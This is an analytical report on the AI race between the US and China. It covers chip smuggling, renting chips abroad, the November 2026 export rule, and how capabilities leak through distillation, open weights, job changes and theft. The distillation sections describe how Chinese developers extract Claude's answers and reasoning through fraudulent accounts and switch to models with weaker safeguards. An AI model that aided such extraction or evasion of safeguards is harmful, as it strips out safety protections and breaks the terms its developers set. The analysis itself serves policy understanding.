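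Two cases make up nearly 90% of the known volume. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. Epoch estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, which would be equivalent to about 29,000 H100s at the same rate. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

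Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on smugglers being caught. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing servers had as much compute per dollar as Super Micro's, the $3.2 billion difference would equal the compute of about 180,000 H100s. Some of these servers may be the ones in the indictment, and trade records can disagree for innocent reasons.

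Small quantities can matter too if the aim is to deny chips to the Chinese military. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, enough for many research projects. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

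The "Chinese-designed" row may include a larger breach of export controls than the smuggling row. Huawei's 910B and 910C chips make up about 700,000 of the row's 904,000 H100-equivalents, and TSMC may have made the dies for most of them. Without these chips and the smuggled ones, China would have had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. The difference is three-quarters of a doubling, so China's lag in compute would have been about five to nine months longer. This is an upper estimate, since SMIC made some of the dies and Chinese companies could have rented more chips instead.

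#### Chips rented abroad

Renting is the largest channel, and the rules allowed it before November 2026, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. The largest single item ChinaTalk lists is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses. The rented chips are newer and faster than most of those in China.

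ChinaTalk doubts that chips in data centres outside China are much use for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. This is not convincing, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. The developer only has to send in the training data at the start and collect the model at the end. 80,000 Hours describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

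Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad outright. Feith says that after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework in May 2025, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Feith asked Congress to find out how many chips had been sold this way, and to whom.

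#### Licensed H200s

The H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, could have become the largest channel. McGuire calculated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million of them in 2026. Those chips would provide more compute than the total in ChinaTalk's estimate, and China would not produce that much by itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith. The Commerce Department had attached fairly restrictive conditions to the licences, and 80,000 Hours says that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese government limited the supply of American compute more than the American government did. Beijing could change its mind at any time, so an estimate that counts H200 sales as zero could quickly become outdated.

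### What the rule of 19 November 2026 licenses

The November 2026 rule is the first to cover rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes.

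Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. At the rate in the first section's worked example, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train a frontier model. Universities and small companies can therefore keep renting without a licence, while any data centre that trains large models for a Chinese developer is far above the limit.

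Under the rule, BIS will review applications for these arrangements case by case rather than ban them, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many licences BIS grants. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

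Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. BIS may find it hard to tell whether a cluster is used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies are exempt there if they report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, and new limits on chips that factories make for designers that the US has not approved. Those limits target the kind of order Huawei used to get its dies from TSMC.

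Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese companies can keep using the million or so H100-equivalents they rent abroad until then.

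## How model capabilities reach followers: distillation, published weights, shared research and theft

A follower can get capabilities from the leader without getting its chips. It can train on answers from the leader's models (distillation), download models whose weights are public, read research papers, hire the people who wrote them, or steal files. American officials worry most about distillation. There is good evidence that Chinese developers do it on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence about how much capability it transfers.

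### How one model learns from another

Helen Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". If the teacher gives each possible next word w a probability p(w), and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

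−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

summed over all words, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. An outside customer of a commercial model usually gets only text, in which each word is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. Training on enough of that text pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but less efficiently. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

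To distil a competitor's model, a developer first chooses questions in the area it wants to improve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tens of thousands of variations on a single request, such as a request for expert data analysis, arriving from hundreds of accounts. Questions can also come from real users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its customers' coding sessions with its own model and ran them through Anthropic's Claude.

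The developer then collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, but the reasoning can run to thousands of words, and the student can learn from each of them. This is why American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and why Chinese developers have tried to recover it. The developer can discard bad answers by running code, checking numerical results or using a model to grade text.

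Training on the answers that remain takes little compute. Suppose a developer collects 100 million answers of 2,000 tokens each and trains the 400-billion-weight model from the first section's example on them. By the same rule of thumb, that takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹¹), or about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is 0.5% of the operations used in the model's original training. A cluster of 750 H100s, roughly the size at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence, could do this training in under three weeks.

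After that, the student usually practises by itself through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek published a widely used version, called GRPO, in 2024. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

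If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58 relative to the group. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%, and the model will often have a success to learn from during reinforcement learning.

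The teacher model can help at this stage too. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades provide the reward when no computer program can check the result. Anthropic also says that Z.ai had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests.

### Which skills transfer

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained two copies of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that has 32 billion weights. The first copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The second trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, with no reinforcement learning. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the first copy and R1 the distilled copy closed.

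| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only | R1 (the teacher) | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

Distillation did better on all three tests, with the largest margin in mathematics and the smallest in science. This is probably because science questions depend more on stored knowledge, which a small model has less room for, while a method of working through problems can be reused from one to the next. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had the model's complete reasoning. A company distilling Claude or GPT gets less, so these results are probably near the upper end of what an outsider could achieve with a student model this small.

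Distillation transfers style most easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly improved on tests of factual accuracy, and using a stronger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Distillation can therefore improve a model's ranking in user votes such as Arena more than it improves the model's ability.

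Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation. The student will make mistakes that the teacher did not make, and the teacher's examples may not show how to recover from them. If the student goes wrong on 1% of steps and never recovers, it has an 82% chance of completing a 20-step task (0.99²⁰) and a 13% chance of completing a 200-step one. Reinforcement learning helps because it lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. The limits of imitation would fit the weakness of Chinese models on long tasks in government tests, but a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would produce the same weakness.

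Anthropic warns that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer. It says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with software tools), with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The gains extended to biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures for these gains, so outsiders can't check how large they were.

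### Why a follower still needs compute

Distillation improves a model that someone has already trained, and in the example above that training takes 200 times as much compute as the distillation. Reinforcement learning then needs many attempts at every problem, and the finished model needs chips to serve its users. Toner says that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work but can't be used to steal a whole model. DeepSeek similarly wrote in the R1 paper that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

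The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, says that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation and expected the new limits on rented chips to push the launch into 2027. Losing either American models' answers or rented chips apparently slows the company, so the answers have not replaced the chips.

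### How much distillation American companies and agencies have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had found several more developers, and the counts were much higher.

| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
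|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, but no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 200 million". Alibaba's use grew especially fast. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to two senators, counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day. The average for May to July was 1.6 million a day, and the peak was nearly 3 million. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection rather than more distillation.

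The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Kratsios wrote that entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Defense One (2026) notes that the memo doesn't name any company. The memo's claim about results is fairly modest. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

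The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory on 8 September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their statement that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and dated the activity back to at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they thought it "likely" that the Chinese government knew about the activity, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered it.

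The agencies also said that the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 model leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies listed Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for its Kimi models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last few weeks of K3's training.

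*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times in November, presents evidence from the Chinese side, drawn from a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

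Chinese researchers wrote about this work openly, so the records are hard to dismiss as American allegations. Much of the review concerns small models that are cheap to run, including in factories, where the Chinese government encourages distillation without telling companies to distil American models. The review establishes that the practice is common in China, but it is weaker evidence about the few Chinese models near the frontier.

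### Replies from Chinese developers and the limits of the counts

Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. In July, the company credited original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. That could be true even if the American agencies are right, because a better architecture helps a model learn more from any data, including distilled data.

When American officials raised distillation with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended it as a standard method of AI development, according to The Straits Times. They were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment. A commentary from Fudan University described the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Distillation is a standard method, as the officials said, but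 the American complaint is about fake accounts, broken terms of service and the aim of building a competing product.

A count of exchanges is also a poor measure of capability gained. An exchange can be a one-line answer or part of hours of programming. Z.ai used most of its about 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's replies, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

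More exchanges don't necessarily add much either. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on reasoning from Google's Gemini. Before training, the model solved 27% of 30 competition problems. It solved 37% after training on 1,000 random examples, 50% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen ones, and 53%, or one more problem, after training on all 59,000. The base model evidently had most of the ability already, and a few good examples brought it out. So even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could have been valuable, and Alibaba's 151 million were probably not 1,000 times as valuable.

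Well-informed people disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In April, Toner thought it gave them at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely. An American official told Reuters in November that Washington believes it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The companies and agencies that published the counts had reasons to stress distillation. Anthropic, for example, competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. But so many companies probably would not go to this much trouble if distillation were of little use.

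### Published weights and published research

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that open weights give a follower the whole model to inspect and modify. The best-known military case in China is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported on in November 2024. Researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, built it to gather and process intelligence by further training a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could do little to enforce the ban.

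The Chinese army gained little from ChatBIT. When the researchers described it in June 2024, the Llama model they used was about a year old and far weaker than the best closed models. Their dataset of 100,000 dialogues was also small. The Chinese military now has better options. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the military has been buying DeepSeek's models, including to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

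Followers can learn a method from published research, but they still have to do the training themselves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public 2017 paper. Huawei's PanGu-α of 2021 used this design, as do DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. CSIS cites another example, PyTorch, which Meta released for free and many developers use to build and train models. Calling such sharing leakage would be strange, because the creators meant everyone to have their work, and American developers benefited from it as much as Chinese ones.

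American companies now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. So followers learn less from papers than they used to, which makes people who know the unpublished methods more valuable.

### Researchers who change jobs, and theft

Toner says that the secret behind an improvement in training may fit in one sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers. In one prominent case, Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research on its AI models. Such moves are legal, though researchers may not take confidential files or disclose trade secrets. They will still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of experiments.

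Theft can transfer the same knowledge without anyone changing jobs. Toner lists three recent cases:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
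- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

Only Ding's case had an established link to China, and chip designs are of limited use to a country that can't manufacture the chips. None of the thieves is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model. Stealing weights would be far more serious, because the thief would have the model's full capability without training it, possibly before the public did. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, so copying them unnoticed would be hard but possible. A 2024 RAND study found many security weaknesses that AI companies could fix immediately, and others that would take years of investment.

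### Weights and methods that flow out of China

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so open weights now spread capabilities mostly from China to the rest of the world. American companies use these models too. Airbnb's head, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Just Security points out that sanctions on Chinese developers would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on their models.

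Methods also flow from followers to the leader. The Allen Institute for AI, a laboratory in Seattle, used DeepSeek's GRPO method to train its OLMo 2 32B model in 2025. In the model from the second section, this means that the leader also gains from diffusion, so its lead does not equal its own research minus what the follower receives.

Publication also spreads distilled capabilities within China. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, found that when a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities, others adopt them through open weights and published techniques. A developer blocked from using Claude can therefore still learn from another that has access. Such sharing may become less common, since Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

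### What each route transfers and which laws apply

| Route | What the follower gets | Earliest start | Main legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples of particular skills, for a model it already has | When the teacher goes on sale | Terms of service; sanctions are possible |
| Open weights | A complete model | When the developer publishes it | None beyond the licence terms |
| Published research | Methods | When the paper appears | None, because export rules exempt published material |
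| Researchers who move | Unpublished methods and experience | When the researcher starts work | Trade-secret law |
| Theft | Weights, methods, data or chip designs | Before release, in principle | Criminal and trade-secret law |

A distiller can start collecting a new model's answers within hours of its release. When Anthropic launched a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training on the answers and testing the result still take weeks or months. Distillation also can't begin until outsiders have access to the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. A company that holds back its best model protects it from distillation but gives up revenue, and the weights can still be stolen.

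The chip and equipment controls don't cover a model's answers, and BIS never enforced its one control on weights. Chinese developers who distil Claude break Anthropic's contract terms, but American companies would have to enforce such terms themselves against firms in China.

### Safeguards and sanctions against distillation

American developers look for coordinated patterns of use, check the identity of suspicious customers and limit how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. A system that flags distillation will also flag some ordinary customers. In their September advisory, the agencies suggested that companies subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never know.

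The safeguards seem to work to some extent. Anthropic says Z.ai wanted to distil Fable 5's hacking skills but switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The Business Times reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models after finding Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to distil. A safeguard at one company therefore helps much less if its competitors sell something nearly as good without one. Companies could coordinate, but Just Security says that uncertainty over antitrust law has limited what they share.

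The government could also punish the companies responsible. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would list companies that extract capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions on them. In July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. His doubt is reasonable about the Entity List, because Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from the company in 17 days of June and July 2026.

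## How much of the short lag is due to leakage

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months, even though the United States has 5 to 16 times as much computing power as China. Leakage could explain how Chinese developers stay so close. Nobody can observe how long the lag would be if the controls were in force and nothing leaked, so an analyst would have to estimate it to work out leakage's share. Judging the controls themselves requires a comparison with a world in which the United States never imposed them, which also can't be observed.

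The two comparisons can give opposite impressions. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is seven months, but would be 12 months without leakage and three months without controls. Leakage has then cut the lag by five months, which makes the controls sound like a failure, but even with the leaks they have added four months. The lag could also be seven months if neither the controls nor the leaks had any effect on models.

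A world without leakage would still contain legal chip purchases and published research.

People have offered four explanations for the short lag: leakage, the Chinese developers' own inventions, efficiency gains that the controls forced those developers to make, and a delay before the controls have their main effect. Commentators applied all four to DeepSeek in early 2025.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's V3

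DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Gregory Allen described both in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS in March 2025. V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At the H100's practical speed from the first section, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of what the frontier model in that section's example needed. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could finish the run in 12 days.

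DeepSeek probably had that many. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, later said, citing anonymous industry sources, that the two companies had 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. The H100s would have been illegal, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide them. But its claim to have trained V3 on H800s is believable, because many of its engineering changes are most useful on chips with slow links.

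So V3 did not require smuggled chips. Smuggled chips could still have helped with the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run.

### Copying and invention at DeepSeek

When users asked DeepSeek's early models what they were, the models often answered that they were ChatGPT. CSIS considers this strong evidence of distillation, but it is weaker than that because a model can also learn this answer from ordinary web pages, which by 2024 included a great deal of text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models.

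Ideas may have leaked as well. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some from OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suspects that DeepSeek learned from conversations like these which lines of research had failed. He thinks a team with the right idea could replicate OpenAI's o1 in a few months. R1's lag of about four months is consistent with his account, but also with DeepSeek starting work when OpenAI released the preview of o1, which showed everyone that the approach worked.

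The evidence that DeepSeek invented methods of its own is firmer. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results, and American companies began adapting its methods, which they would not have done if DeepSeek's papers were propaganda. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of these methods and kept them secret, while others were new. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote instructions for Nvidia's chips in PTX, a language closer to the hardware than the one most AI researchers use. This is difficult work that they could not have copied from a chatbot's answers.

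But DeepSeek's inventions mostly made models cheaper, and it followed others in choosing what to build. *The Imitation Trap*, from AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, quotes an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Liang himself worried in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

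A follower gains a lot just from knowing that something can be done. OpenAI showed what was possible when it released ChatGPT and o1, and no export control could have prevented that.

### Whether the controls made Chinese developers more efficient

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". If she is right, the controls themselves helped shorten the lag. The best example is V3, for which DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do so.

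CSIS replies that every leading AI company was already trying to save compute, because it could spend the savings on a better model, and that DeepSeek's gains continued this trend. It adds that DeepSeek might have got much further with more chips. It also says that Nvidia could not meet demand, so the chips it did not sell to China went to other customers, most of them American.

The reply about more chips matters most. The controls would have helped China only if the efficiency they induced was worth more than the compute they took away. Liang evidently thought it wasn't. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS reports that he also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute for the same result. One estimate discussed below is that better methods cut the compute a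 model needs by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a company would need five to nine months of progress to offset the extra compute.

DeepSeek also published its methods. When American companies adopt a method that halves the cost of training, both sides get twice as much out of their chips, so the ratio between them stays the same. A follower can shorten its lag through efficiency only with methods that the leader lacks or can't use.

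### Why the controls may not have taken full effect

The October 2022 rule had a flaw that delayed its effect. American officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, while Nvidia spent years designing a new chip that complied. Instead, Nvidia slowed the links on finished A100s by blowing electrical fuses that it builds into every chip, and it needed only minor re-engineering to produce the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the loophole until October 2023. V3 came out 14 months after that, trained on chips from the year between the original rule and the fix.

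This explains DeepSeek's success well, but it also lets defenders of the controls keep postponing the date by which the controls should work. In March 2025, CSIS expected their greatest effects to be "still well ahead in the future". In July 2026, Chinese models were four to seven months behind in the American and British government tests, about as far as R1 had been.

The controls may have had more effect on how many people can use Chinese models than on how good the models are. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that, days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted its service was very slow, and that DeepSeek held back a model to avoid similar trouble. DeepSeek had also temporarily stopped accepting new users after releasing R1. It blamed cyberattacks, though CSIS thinks a shortage of chips is far more likely. A capability index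 wouldn't show this effect because it doesn't count users.

Open weights reduce the damage to Chinese developers. If Moonshot can't serve a customer, the customer can run the model on someone else's chips, including American ones.

### How falling compute requirements spread capabilities

A follower can reach the leader's old level without stealing or inventing anything, because the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises objects in photographs with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell almost fourfold each year.

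Costs fall for two reasons. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these cut costs by a factor of about 3.5 a year (1.4 × 2.5). Chip controls limit the hardware gains, since a Chinese developer can't freely buy the newest chips, but they don't stop the developer from using better algorithms.

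Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The "performance effect" is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. For example, a large company might be the first to build a model with some new ability, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual. By the time the individual succeeds, the large company has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can afford. So a developer that matches last year's best model is not necessarily catching up with the leader.

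The lead can still disappear if there is a limit to how good a model can usefully be. Once the leader reaches that limit, it gains nothing from cheaper training and the others catch up.

The simplest form of the model assumes that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. But Pilz and colleagues point out that unpublished methods spread only through leaks, job changes or independent discovery. Some of what looks like an ordinary fall in costs may therefore depend on leakage.

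### Estimating the lag from compute

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long the lag should be. Suppose the leader trains with 16 times as much compute as the follower. The follower can match the leader's model once better methods have cut the compute it needs by a factor of 16, so

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)

The efficiency factor is how many times less compute a given level of ability requires each year, and estimates of it vary enormously:

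- **3 times a year.** This is the standard older figure. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.
- **6 times a year.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first measured how much ability rises with compute among Meta's Llama models, which share a training method within each generation. It then treated any further improvement in frontier models as the result of better methods. The Llama generations gave such different answers that the range is 1 to 50.
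- **60 times a year.** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute with which any model had reached each of several scores between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the trends gave 60, and the median gave 16. The author's own expectation for the next year was about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

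In a comment on the full post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the sixfold estimate, called MIRI's result an overestimate but agreed that 3 is too low.

The formula leaves out something important, which is that the leader's own compute has been growing. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had a year ago. It also has a year's worth of better methods, so its lag should be well under a year. With growth included, the formula becomes

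lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ (ln(efficiency factor) + ln(leader's yearly growth in compute))

The table gives the lag with and without this growth, for the highest and lowest estimates of the American advantage.

| Efficiency factor per year | 16 times the compute, no growth | 16 times the compute, with growth | 5 times the compute, no growth | 5 times the compute, with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
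| 3 | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 60 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

With growth, the estimates run from about three months to 13, and the observed lag of four to eight months falls within that range. On the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, 16 times the compute is worth about 0.47 units of capability, and the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. That implies a lag of about ten months, which is also within that range.

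### Why the gap between estimate and observation isn't leakage

The difference between the estimated and observed lag includes every error in the estimate, and these errors are larger than the lag itself. For example, the formula without growth gives a lag of about 18 months, assuming a compute ratio of 16 and an efficiency factor of 6. If the observed lag is six months, the difference is a year. Including the growth of the leader's compute removes eight or nine months of that difference, and using the lower compute ratio removes the rest, so the whole year can be explained without leakage.

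A good fit doesn't rule leakage out either, because the inputs can already reflect it. China's compute includes smuggled chips, and the efficiency factor may include gains from distillation, since a model trained on another model's answers benefits from the compute used to train that other model. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models for this reason, so its factor of 6 is a better estimate than 60 for a follower that copies nothing.

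The agreement among the lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of about 3 times a year measure different things. One actually measures the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because companies distil their own large models into small ones.

A follower with little compute may not get the full benefit of better methods. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from methods that help more as compute increases. If Chinese developers train smaller models, their efficiency factor is lower than the leader's, so the expected lag is longer.

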